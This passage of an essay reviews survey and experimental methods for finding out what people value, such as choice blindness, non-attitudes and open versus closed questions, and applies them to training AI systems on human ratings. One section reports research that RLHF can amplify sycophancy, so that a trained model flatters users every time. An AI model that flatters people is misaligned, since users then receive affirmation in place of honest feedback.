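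Group averages are more useful than individual scores because random errors shrink as the sample grows. A developer could compare two pools of raters, or check whether a pool that reports no preference between two groups reacts faster to one combination. But averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, such as greater familiarity with one set of names. Comparing groups that took the same test is therefore safer than reporting what percentage of people are biased.

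The 2009 review also covered areas other than prejudice, including consumer choices, politics, alcohol and drug use, and close relationships. In seven of its nine areas, direct questions predicted behaviour better than the IAT. In *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test*, Karpinski and Hilton (2001) likewise found that people's stated attitudes predicted their behaviour but their IAT scores did not. It therefore makes sense to start with direct questions for most dispositions.

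A taste for praise would be particularly hard to test with an IAT, which compares two categories. If the categories were "praise" and "criticism", the praise words would themselves be pleasant, so almost everyone would be faster at pairing them with other pleasant words, including people who want honest criticism.

In six studies reported in *Facing one's implicit biases*, Hahn and Gawronski had people look at pictures of minority groups and predict their reactions on an upcoming IAT. Afterwards, participants were more willing to acknowledge bias. This suggests a simpler method for developers, who could ask people to notice their first reactions to a flattering answer and a blunt one before asking which they would want from an AI system. Nobody has shown that this works for flattery, but it would record both a person's reaction and their opinion of it.

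As with a list experiment, the researcher still has to choose the topic. The novelist's test could show a preference between his sister and his editor only because someone had thought to include their photographs.

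## When choices contradict answers, or no settled attitude exists

People can answer honestly and still be wrong, because they often don't know why they choose as they do. A researcher can instead watch what they choose, but one choice usually fits several values. And sometimes a person has no settled attitude for the researcher to find by either method.

### The reasons people give

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

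Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their choices by applying general theories of what usually causes such choices, not by looking inward. Another of their experiments supports this better than the one with stockings. In it, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted almost the same effect. Apparently, students who had read the full scene could identify what had moved them no better than if they had guessed.

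Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people in these experiments may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that they themselves chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper may know that she was comparing how sheer the stockings looked without knowing why the last pair looked sheerest.

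People report what drives their choices much more accurately when the relevant factors are in front of them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. Each option had nine listed attributes, such as size or quality of plot. People then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and a statistical model estimated the weights from their choices. For the average person, reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and at 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for homes. When observers saw the same choices and were paid to guess the weights, their correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the choosers probably knew something about their weights that observers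 couldn't infer from the choices.

So survey designers can reasonably ask the novelist how much he cares about accuracy, tone and length when the answers he compares differ visibly in all three. They should be more cautious about asking why he liked an answer, because the cause may be something he never considered, such as which answer came last.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Counting everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed raises this to at most 26%. Johansson and colleagues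 call the effect choice blindness.

Many people explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes mentioning features that only the wrong face had. They sounded as confident and gave as much detail as when they explained their real choices. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, so some trace of the real choice survived.

The same thing happens when people compare AI answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people each choose the better answer in 20 pairs. After four of these choices, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. People objected to only 9% of these 200 swaps. In earlier experiments that Wu reviews, people noticed more of the swaps, between a third and a half, when the subject was their own moral attitudes, but many still defended the opposite of what they had said.

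Wu takes this as evidence that the labels used to train AI models are unreliable. That goes too far, because the swap came after people had chosen and didn't alter their original choices. Many of the choices were probably close calls, too, since these raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. And 40% of participants showed some sign of having noticed the swap, so a few may have seen it and not bothered to say so. The experiment casts more doubt on written reasons, because a reason someone gives after ranking two answers may describe the answer on the screen and have little to do with why they made their choice.

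### Destroying other people's money

Few values surveys ask people whether they would like to make a stranger poorer, but economists have tested whether people will do it when given the chance. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, put 116 people in groups of four, where they earned money by betting. Two people in each group, chosen alphabetically, also received larger stakes and a gift. Everyone could then pay 2 to 25 pence for each pound of the others' money they wanted to destroy. In the main sessions, 62.5% did so, and people lost nearly half of their earnings on average.

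Much of this was probably a protest against the gifts. People who had not received gifts seemed to care whether others deserved their money, and the richest players generally lost the most. To remove this motive, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, gave 40 students earnings that were equal on average and let pairs of them destroy each other's money for free over several rounds. Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions when the victim could see who was responsible, and in 39.4% when random losses could hide who was responsible.

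In Abbink and Herrmann's *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009), players had to pay to destroy money. Jeon and Mago report in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (2026) that about a quarter of them still did so when they could hide what they had done, and 10% when they could not.

It is tempting to put all of this down to spite, but Jeon and Mago list several other motives. A simplified version of their formula has a player destroy money if

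α + βδ + r + s > c

Here c is what destroying the money costs him, and δ is the damage to the other player. The term α is his pleasure in the act itself, βδ is his pleasure in the damage, r is his wish to hit back at someone who has harmed him or might be about to, and s is the value he places on the change in their relative incomes. Seeing him destroy money shows only that the sum on the left is greater than c, not which term made it so.

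Experimenters can remove some of these terms. If the other player can't do any harm, r should be close to zero. In one experiment that Jeon and Mago describe, players could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave him unable to retaliate. When both partners had this power, the destruction rate was 77.8%. When only one had it, nobody used it. Other one-sided experiments found rates of 4%, 11% and 15.5%. Only a minority of people therefore seem to act from pure spite, and fear explains much of the rest. In *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025) combined 95 studies and found that people destroyed others' earnings in about 30% of cases, but these included feuds, contests and games with retaliation, so the average doesn't measure pure spite alone.

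People don't seem to be hiding this tendency from researchers. Jeon and Mago report a comparison by Masclet and Rebière in which people destroyed slightly less with real money than they said they would with imaginary money. If that holds generally, a questionnaire could have detected the tendency by asking about it.

### Imagined and real moral choices

Answers about imaginary situations are not always so accurate. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) let people keep money if another person received painful electric shocks. People who only imagined the situation said they would keep much less than others kept when they believed the shocks were real. A wish to look good could explain some of the difference. People also seem to have had trouble picturing what they would do, since a fuller description of the situation in a second study brought imagined choices closer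 to real ones.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, asked people to choose between letting five mice receive a shock and pressing a button to shock one other mouse instead. Some people only imagined the choice, while others thought it was real, though no mouse received a shock. Those who imagined it were about twice as likely to leave the button alone. People disagree about which choice is right, so the imagined answers were not obviously more flattering. People's answers to other hypothetical dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button, but predicted how they felt about the choice.

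Neither experiment shows which choice better reflects a person's values. Someone who keeps the money may never have cared much about the victim, or he may be giving in to a temptation he would rather resist.

### Hidden motives

In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson offer a general explanation for why people's conduct differs from what they say. They argue that people often act to gain status or allies and hide this from themselves, because a motive is easier to hide from others if you don't know you have it. On this account, people give to charity partly to look generous, but sincerely believe they give only to help.

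Critics can object that such a theory fits any behaviour. If the novelist seeks praise, he is vain, and if he seeks criticism, he wants to look like a serious artist. The theory is testable only if it predicts what would be different without the hidden motive. It can do this for charity, because people who want to look generous should give less when nobody will know, and people who want to help should give more when the money would help more.

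Simler and Hanson cite evidence of this sort, including a survey in which people offered about the same amount to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. But people struggle to imagine large numbers whatever their motives, so the result doesn't favour their explanation over simple confusion. The finding that people give more in public is better evidence, though it shows only that reputation matters to some extent. Simler and Hanson's thesis is a good source of hypotheses to test, but it doesn't justify assuming that a flattering explanation is false.

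### Should an AI system go by words or choices?

In the flattery experiments described earlier, people tended to prefer affirming chatbots. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia argue in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which Wu cites, that training can strengthen such a preference. Suppose raters choose the more flattering of two answers 55% of the time, so the reward function scores it slightly higher. A model that always gave the highest-scoring answer would flatter people every time.

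Developers could instead go by what people say they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two approaches with 267 Americans. Each person chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One agent was given the choices and another the instructions, and both predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs. The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time, the agent with the instructions 71%, and an agent with no information about the person 65%.

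An agent that saw just two informative choices did as well as one that read the person's instructions. Those choices could be between closely matched lotteries or come from a set designed to catch departures from standard economic theory. Two easy choices were not enough, because most people make the same ones. When the AI model wrote the instructions itself after seeing someone's choices, an agent that followed them was right 73% of the time. People's preferences could therefore be put into words, but people had trouble doing it themselves. They were also poor at judging which method suited them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which could be due to chance.

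The comparison favours choices in one respect, because Ellis and Huang judged both agents by how well they predicted further choices. If someone gambles recklessly and writes "stop me from gambling", the agent that ignores this request will score higher. Ellis and Huang accept that a person's true preference may be unclear when words and choices diverge because of temptation or social desirability bias. Small-stakes lotteries probably involve less of either than flattery does.

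Choices can also mislead in more ordinary ways. The novelist may send each chapter to his sister out of habit, or click an answer by mistake. He may open a flattering chatbot at midnight and regret it in the morning. If both answers he is offered flatter him, we can't tell from his choice whether he likes flattery.

Even a deliberate choice can fit opposite values. Suppose the novelist picks a flattering AI reader over a blunt one halfway through a draft. He may care more about feeling good than about the book. Or he may care so much about the book that he avoids anything that might stop him writing, and he plans to get criticism once the draft is finished. A model trained on this choice would learn to flatter him in either case. Offering him the same two readers after he finishes would help separate the explanations, because only the second predicts that he will switch. Asking him about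 his plans would also help. If he does just like praise, whether an AI system should indulge him is a separate question.

### Answers without attitudes

So far the novelist has had a real attitude, even if it was well hidden. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many survey respondents have none. He compared interviews with the same Americans from 1956, 1958 and 1960 and found that, on several issues, their answers in one interview poorly predicted their answers in the next. He concluded that many of them had been answering more or less at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

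People might also have changed their minds, but three interviews make it possible to check. Suppose opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split, 30% of people have a fixed view, and everyone else mentally tosses a coin each time. The correlation between any two interviews will then be 0.30, however far apart they are. If people instead have real views that drift steadily, a correlation of 0.30 over two years should fall to about 0.09 over four, since 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. Converse found that the correlation hardly fell on the question of whether the government should leave electricity and housing to private business.

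Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions can produce unstable answers from people with stable views. Someone who favours public housing but private power companies has to simplify his opinion to answer a single question about both, and may simplify it differently next time. Converse's data can't fully show how much of the instability comes from the people and how much from the questions.

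Questions about things that don't exist avoid this difficulty, because nobody can have a settled view of them. Bishop and colleagues (1980), in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, asked people in the Cincinnati area about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act". About a third gave an opinion, but far fewer did when interviewers first asked whether they had one. Some people probably guessed from the name what the act did, so their answers may have reflected a real attitude towards government, but not towards the act.

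### Do raters of AI answers have preferences?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training on human rankings described at the beginning. They argue that developers debate how to combine people's judgements without first checking that these express preferences. A rating could be any of four things:

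- A non-attitude, from someone with no view on the matter.
- A constructed preference, which someone forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind.
- A measurement artefact, for example because he misread the task.
- A genuine preference, which should survive repetition and rewording and help to predict what he does.

A constructed preference still shows what a person cares about when he considers the matter in a certain way. This is why Ghafouri and colleagues don't want to treat all inconsistency as noise. Suppose the novelist picks the blunter of two answers 75% of the time. He may weakly prefer bluntness in every case, or he may firmly prefer it in half the cases and choose at random in the others, which also gives 75%. The standard way of fitting a reward function would treat these two possibilities alike.

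The researchers looked for inconsistency in two public datasets. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an ordinary greeting, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of identical material differed by at least 15 points, and classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't mean that most ratings are meaningless. Having no firm view of a greeting is also little cause for concern.

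The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI system are. When people rated two requests that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, their two ratings were within 15 points 71% of the time but differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently. But there were only three such pairs, and a rater might reasonably see a difference that the researchers didn't.

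Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests, because consistent raters judged requests more harmful, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a systematic bias. The difference could partly come from the scale, since someone who rates everything between 90 and 100 can't be inconsistent by 15 points. They say nobody has yet shown that removing or discounting inconsistent raters produces a better model.

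Their argument is most convincing as a reason to check whether people have settled attitudes. Many people seem to have stable views on many of these questions, but a dataset with only one rating per person per item can't show which views are stable.

### When the question creates the answer

If people form some preferences only when asked, a researcher may create an attitude by asking about it. Suppose the novelist has never thought about whether an AI system should mention a draft's strengths before its faults. When the researcher asks, he says yes because it sounds polite, and the researcher records a "value" that he didn't hold before the question.

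The new attitude may last. Wu describes follow-up experiments on choice blindness in which people's later choices between faces reflected the choices they wrongly believed they had made. In another experiment, researchers secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, which shifted how they intended to vote. So if someone gives the same answer a month later, that doesn't prove they held the attitude before the first interview.

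### Telling a hidden attitude from an absent one

Repetition is the simplest test, but one repeat says little about one person. Someone who answers a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin will give the same answer twice half the time. The chance that he gives the same answer five times in a row is one in 16. For a group, two interviews are more useful. If everyone without a settled view tosses a coin, then

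share with a settled view = 2 × share giving the same answer twice − 1

If 80% of people give the same answer both times, about 60% have a settled view. This estimate will be too high if people remember and repeat their first answer, so it helps to leave several weeks between interviews.

A settled answer can still be false, so the researcher also needs the tests of secrecy and choice described at the beginning. The novelist's denial that he likes praise would typically produce these patterns:

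| Test | He hides it from others | He hides it from himself | He has no settled attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again weeks later | Same denial | Same denial | Answer often changes |
| Reword the question or change the order | Same denial | Same denial | Answer follows the wording |
| Offer "no opinion" | He probably still denies it | He probably still denies it | He often accepts the offer |
| Guarantee secrecy | He admits it | Same denial | No consistent change |
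| Let him choose repeatedly between unlabelled readers | He keeps choosing praise | He keeps choosing praise | Choices vary with order and mood |

The researcher should shuffle the order of the readers, or a preference for whichever comes last could look like a consistent taste. Asking the question in reverse also helps. If the novelist agrees both that an AI system should begin with strengths and that it should begin with faults, he may just tend to agree with whatever statement he is given.

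These tests can't detect a consistent misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both raters could pass every consistency test while answering different questions. The remedy is to ask people what they took the word to mean.

Testing can also change what it measures. By the fifth interview, the novelist may have developed a firm opinion about praise from being asked so often. His earliest answers are therefore the best evidence of whether he had one before the interviews began.

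## Questions that are never asked

Repeating a question, letting people answer in secret and observing their choices can only test attitudes that somebody has thought to ask about. An unasked question here means one that would reveal a disposition but that neither the researchers nor the participants raise. A question may go unasked because its subject seems too obvious, is taboo or lies outside the organisers' concepts, or because somebody benefits from keeping it off the agenda.

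### Why nobody asks

People tend not to tell others what they assume the others already know. *The Science of Asking Questions* (Schaeffer and Presser, 2003) describes how this habit carries over into surveys. Someone who has just rated his marriage may take a question about his life as a whole to mean everything except his marriage. People can also leave out wants that are already satisfied. Before September 2001, hardly any Americans named terrorism when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem. That October, 46% did. Americans had presumably wanted not to be attacked before then too, but had little reason to say so.

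Taboos can stop researchers from asking questions, as well as respondents from answering them. In 1989 Margaret Thatcher's government refused to pay for a national survey of sexual behaviour in Britain, so the Wellcome Trust, a charity, funded it instead. The researchers still left out masturbation, because people had reacted with distaste and embarrassment when it came up during the planning. They included it in the next survey, about ten years later, and 73% of men and 37% of women said they had masturbated in the previous four weeks. Some people probably still denied it, but the first survey had produced no figure that could be corrected for such denials.

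Sometimes organisers don't ask a question because they lack the concept behind it. Around 1970, the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede used surveys of IBM employees to identify four dimensions on which national cultures differ. Michael Bond, a psychologist in Hong Kong, suspected that Western researchers had overlooked things that matter to Chinese people. He asked Chinese scholars to list their culture's basic values and gave the resulting 40 items to students in 22 countries. The answers, published in 1987, revealed a dimension that included persistence and thrift and was unlike any of Hofstede's. Hofstede later adopted it as his fifth. But the Chinese list had nothing corresponding to one of his original four, how threatened people feel by uncertainty.

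The neighbouring Indiana steel towns of Gary and East Chicago show how a powerful interest can keep a subject off the agenda. Both had filthy air, but East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949 and Gary waited until 1962. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson traces much of the delay to U.S. Steel, which had founded Gary and dominated its economy, whereas East Chicago had several large employers. U.S. Steel hardly had to oppose anything, because its reputation was enough to discourage people from raising the matter.

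How researchers can fix a missing question depends on why it was never asked. If the topic seemed too obvious, they can ask about it anyway, and if it is taboo, they can ask in private. If they lack the concept, they need help from people who think differently. They need a different sponsor if the current one would rather not know the answer.

### Power over the agenda

Crenson was applying an idea from two political scientists, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz. Their *Two Faces of Power* (1962) criticises colleagues who judged who had power by who won open disputes. It describes a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting, then says nothing when the meeting comes. He may fear looking disloyal, expect nobody to support him, or assume that a committee would shelve his proposal. Anyone who read the minutes would find no dispute and might conclude that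 everybody was content. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), also by Bachrach and Baratz, uses the term "nondecision-making" for the practice of limiting decisions to issues that are safe for those in power.

Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that power can work by shaping people's wants so that they never form a grievance. A woman who has always heard that her low position is natural may not think of objecting to it, and a survey would record her as satisfied. Lukes held that such a person could still have a real interest in things being different.

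Critics such as Nelson Polsby replied that nobody can check such claims. Countless things fail to happen in any town, and a researcher who picks one as evidence of a suppressed interest may only be describing what he himself would want. If both complaints and contentment would count as evidence that the woman was oppressed, no answer she gives could count against the theory.

Lukes thought comparisons could help explain why people stay quiet. If two towns have equally dirty air and only the one with a dominant employer stays quiet, the employer is a plausible explanation. He also pointed to what people do when they get an opportunity. Some low-caste Indians converted to other religions, which would be surprising if they had fully accepted their place.

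This answers the objection only in part. Lukes assumed that people would rather not be poisoned if they could have clean air without losing their jobs, which may not have been possible in Gary. Residents who weighed the two and said nothing were making a trade-off, which they could do without anyone shaping their wants. A private survey that asked about clean air with and without job losses could have distinguished such a trade-off from shaped wants. A private question would also work for the silent professor, but less well for someone who has never formed the wish, because she might make up an answer on the spot. Claims about interests that people don't recognise are therefore best treated as suggestions for what to ask or compare.

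The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu made a related argument in his 1972 lecture *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*. He thought pollsters assume that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions have the same value, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. To examine the third assumption, he and his colleagues searched the archives of French polling agencies. They found fewer than 20 questions about education from between 1960 and the student revolt of May 1968, and more than 200 from the years after it. Parents presumably cared about schools before 1968, but Bourdieu thought the agencies took up the subject only once it had become a political problem.

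Pollsters naturally ask about what is in the news, so their timing doesn't seem to show that anyone was suppressing the subject, and the lecture's title is an exaggeration. But anyone who now wants to know what the French thought about schools in 1965 will still find very little.

One way to limit a sponsor's control is to let an opponent help write the questionnaire. Schuman (2012), in *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us"*, recalls doing this when he directed a survey centre at the University of Michigan. A medical society wanted to measure public support for using animals from pounds in research, and he agreed to run the survey only if an opponent of the practice helped draft it. The two sides agreed on most of the wording but not on two of the questions, so Schuman tried both versions on random parts of the sample. In one case the wording clearly changed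 the result. Joint drafting should stop either side from leaving out questions that embarrass it, but it won't add questions that neither side has thought of or that both would rather avoid.

### What people volunteer and what they choose

Another approach is to let respondents raise missing topics themselves by asking open questions, which they answer in their own words. Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott compared these with closed questions, which offer a list of answers, in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987). In a 1986 survey, they asked Americans for the most important event or change of the previous 50 years. Only 1% volunteered the invention of the computer, but 30% chose it from a list, according to figures from Schuman's 2008 book quoted by the politics site Good Authority.

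Schuman and Scott also made a deliberately odd list of four national problems, including pollution and the quality of public schools. Only about 2% of people named any of the four when asked an open question. When given the list, 60% chose one of them, even though the interviewers had told them they could name something else.

The table also includes two similar comparisons, one from an earlier experiment by Schuman and Stanley Presser on what children most need to learn and one from a poll after the 2008 presidential election.

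| Question | Answer | Volunteered it | Chose it when given a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important event or change in 50 years | Invention of the computer | 1% | 30% |
| Most important national problem | Any of four rarely named problems | 2% | 60% |
| Most important thing to prepare children for life | To think for themselves | 5% | 62% |
| Issue that mattered most to your vote, 2008 | The economy | 35% | 58% |
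| Issue that mattered most to your vote, 2008 | Anything not on the list | 43% | 8% |

The last two rows come from Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*. People who got the closed question heard a list of five issues and could volunteer another. Hardly any did, whereas 43% of those who got the open question named an issue outside the five. If we ignore people who gave no answer, the economy made up 61% of the mentions of the five issues in the open version and 63% in the closed one. The list therefore didn't particularly favour the economy over the other four issues, but mostly drew in people who would otherwise have named something else.

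The same thing happened when Schuman and Presser asked what people would most prefer in a job. One version of the question offered five answers, including high income, security and short hours. Salganik reports in *Wiki surveys* that nearly 60% of the answers to the open version fell outside those five.

Leaving out an option can also distort the support for the options that remain. After a police sergeant, James Crowley, arrested the Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates at his home in 2009, two polls asked who was to blame. One poll offered "both" as an answer, and 29% chose it while 11% blamed Crowley. The other didn't offer it, and 10% volunteered "both" while 25% blamed Crowley. Some people who seemed to take sides had probably just picked the closest answer available.

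So closed questions miss concerns the researcher didn't list, and open questions miss things that people would recognise as important if someone mentioned them. Neither 1% nor 30% is obviously the true figure for the computer. People who got the open question may have understood "event" to mean something like a war, while those who got the list could see that inventions counted. Schaeffer and Presser give this experiment as an example of how answer options affect how people interpret a question.

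Schuman and Scott, quoted in Mystery Pollster (2006), advised researchers to give up on measuring preferences, or even their ranking, in any absolute sense. They recommended studying changes over time and differences between groups instead, since the same question presumably distorts every group's answers in roughly the same way. This is good advice for a sociologist, but it is less useful to a developer who has to decide whether a model should put honesty above kindness, because that decision depends on the ranking itself.

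### Open questions have a frame too

People answering an open question still keep to the subject it sets. Since 1950, more than 450 surveys have asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, and in the years before 2011 few people mentioned the environment. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) tested four versions of the question, each on a random part of a sample of 906 people.

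| What the question asked for | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world if nobody acts to prevent it | 10% | 25% |

A telephone survey found a similar shift, with mentions of global warming or the environment rising from 2% with the usual wording to 21% with the last one. The answers are compatible, since someone can reasonably think that unemployment is the worst problem in America today and that climate change will be the worst problem in the world in the future. But a newspaper that relied on the usual question would conclude that almost nobody prioritized the environment.

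Pew Research Center finds that people are much more likely to mention a topic in an open answer if closed questions have just raised it, and it usually puts open questions near the beginning of its surveys.

Many people skip open questions. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* examined 92 of them from online surveys between 2018 and 2021. On average, about 18% of people left them blank, compared with 1–2% for closed questions. Only 3% of Democrats skipped a question about whom they wanted as their presidential candidate, but 52% of respondents skipped one about what else would reduce inequality between black and white people. The questions that took the most thought had a median nonresponse rate about three times that of the easiest. Values are often hard to put into words, so an open question about them may mostly record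 the views of people who find this easy.

Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, found experimentally that open comments do, on balance, reflect the concerns that matter to respondents. This suggests that the concerns people volunteer are worth taking seriously, but not that the ones they don't mention are unimportant.

Researchers can combine open and closed questions. In *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments*, Singer and Couper (2017) suggest asking a random sample an open question before writing a closed one. For example, asking people which actions they would count as abortion would show whether anyone includes contraception, which a researcher might not think to list. In 1966, Schuman had proposed the cheaper method of asking a random subset of respondents "why?" after closed questions.

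Salganik and Karen Levy developed a survey in which people vote on pairs of ideas and can add their own. New York City used it in 2010 to collect proposals for a greener city, starting with 25 ideas from the Mayor's Office. Participants submitted 464 more, subject to the office's approval, and eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas were theirs. The result shows that officials had missed most of the ideas that participants liked best, but not that participants had better ideas than officials. Even if the office had rejected half of the submissions, participants would have supplied 90% of the ideas in the vote, so chance alone would have given them about nine of the top ten.

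### What 1,500 people asked of AI

The largest collection of open answers about AI behaviour discussed here comes from PRISM, one of the datasets Ghafouri and colleagues checked for inconsistent ratings. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed these answers in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). They studied what 1,500 English-speaking online workers from 75 countries wrote when they imagined instructing a model how to behave. The answers averaged about 40 words, and one researcher sorted them all using a list of 51 values and traits.

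Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49%. Warmth and helpfulness followed at 23%, then usefulness and politeness at 22% each. Eighteen percent said they did not want an AI system to be biased or to influence their opinions. About 15% mentioned human-like behaviour, of whom 57% wanted it and 33% didn't.

The open format showed differences that a list of options would have hidden. Some people who asked for truth wanted sources or expert consensus, others wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and a few wanted unpopular views they thought models were suppressing. On a closed question, they would all have ticked "truthfulness". People also attached conditions, for example that a model should never sound human unless asked to.

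Ten of the values on the list received no requests. One was social recognition, which in the research the list draws on means respect and approval from others. This is close to what the novelist enjoys, and in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues more than half of the participants preferred the chatbot that affirmed them. Yet none of the 1,500 workers asked for it, at least as the researcher sorted their answers. A few came close, including one who wanted AI to make people feel heard and that their opinion matters, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale discuss under human-like behaviour. When a second researcher independently sorted a tenth of the answers, the two agreed only moderately (a score of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so one shouldn't rely too heavily on the exact zero.

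When nobody mentions a value, we also learn little about how many people would accept it if someone offered it. By a common rule of thumb, if none of n people mention something, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 3/n of such people would mention it, which is 0.2% for 1,500 people. This limit applies only to mentioning something unprompted, and the computer experiment showed that the share of people who do so can differ greatly from the share who choose the same thing from a list.

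Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think it likely that people left out some features because they took them for granted. But more than a fifth of people in their study asked for politeness, even though most models were already polite. The instructions also affected the answers. They mentioned that a model might behave differently in professional work and in storytelling, and many people then made that distinction.

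### How lists of values grew

The list of traits came from a framework based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had to add human-like behaviour and seeking a relationship with the user. One researcher had first read all the answers without a fixed list. If the team had started with the framework alone, it would have had no category for the 229 answers that mentioned human-like behaviour.

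Schwartz's list of values has also grown. His 1992 theory had ten, among them security, achievement, benevolence and tradition. He considered spirituality but left it out because its meaning varied too much across cultures. In 2012 he and his colleagues refined the ten values into 19 and tested them with a new questionnaire on 6,059 people in ten countries.

Schwartz's list of values grew from 10 in 1992 to 19, mostly by dividing old values more finely. Security became personal and societal security, and benevolence became caring for others and being dependable. Two of the 19, humility and face, fell between the old categories. Face means protecting one's public image and avoiding humiliation. A novelist who dreads bad reviews would score high on it, whereas the older list would have divided his concern between power and security. Schwartz regards values as a continuum, like colours, so the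 count depends partly on where he draws the lines, and the longer list doesn't mean that researchers had overlooked nine values in 1992.

Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues, who developed moral foundations theory, believed that psychologists had concentrated on harm and fairness, so they also asked people about loyalty, authority and purity. American conservatives gave these three much more weight than liberals did. A survey about only harm and fairness would have missed a large part of what conservatives say they care about.

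The longer list still described some people poorly. Libertarians tended to score fairly low on all five foundations, but they valued liberty more than liberals or conservatives did when Ravi Iyer and colleagues (2012) added questions about it in a study that included 11,994 libertarians. Without those questions, the low scores could have suggested that libertarians had weak moral convictions. Haidt's team also offered $1,000 to anyone who could demonstrate a missing foundation, and the suggestions included ownership and waste. A new questionnaire in 2023 split fairness into equality and proportionality (people getting what they deserve) but did not include liberty. Researchers can therefore learn something important from a new question without settling whether it should stay on the list.

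### Estimating what nobody has said

These lists grew by trial and error, and we can't tell from their history how much is still missing. Ecologists estimate how many species they have failed to catch from the number they have caught only once or twice, and the same arithmetic works for themes in answers to open-ended questions.

Suppose researchers collect 1,000 statements about how an AI system should behave and sort each under one theme. Sixty themes occur once, 30 occur twice, and the rest occur more often. These numbers are invented.

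The mathematician I. J. Good published the first estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Let n be the number of statements and f₁ the number of themes that occur once. Then

chance that the next statement has a new theme ≈ f₁/n = 60/1,000 = 6%

Of the 1,000 statements, 60 have a theme that no other statement shares. A statement picked at random therefore has a 6% chance of having a theme absent from the other 999. The next statement collected should have about the same chance of having a new theme.

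We can also estimate the number of missing themes. With f₂ for the number of themes that occur twice, the statistician Anne Chao showed in 1984 that we should expect

unseen themes ≥ f₁²/(2f₂) = 60²/(2 × 30) = 60

Suppose all the rare themes are equally likely to come up, and each averages λ mentions per 1,000 statements. The numbers of themes with zero, one and two mentions should then be in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Here 30 themes were mentioned twice and 60 were mentioned once, so λ/2 is 30/60 and λ is 1. The number of themes with no mentions should therefore equal the number with one, which is 60. Some themes are surely rarer than others, which raises the expected number of unseen themes, so the formula gives a minimum.

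The two estimates are consistent, because sixty themes that each come up once per 1,000 statements would account for 6% of all statements. If all sixty were that common, another 1,000 statements would reveal about 38 of them.

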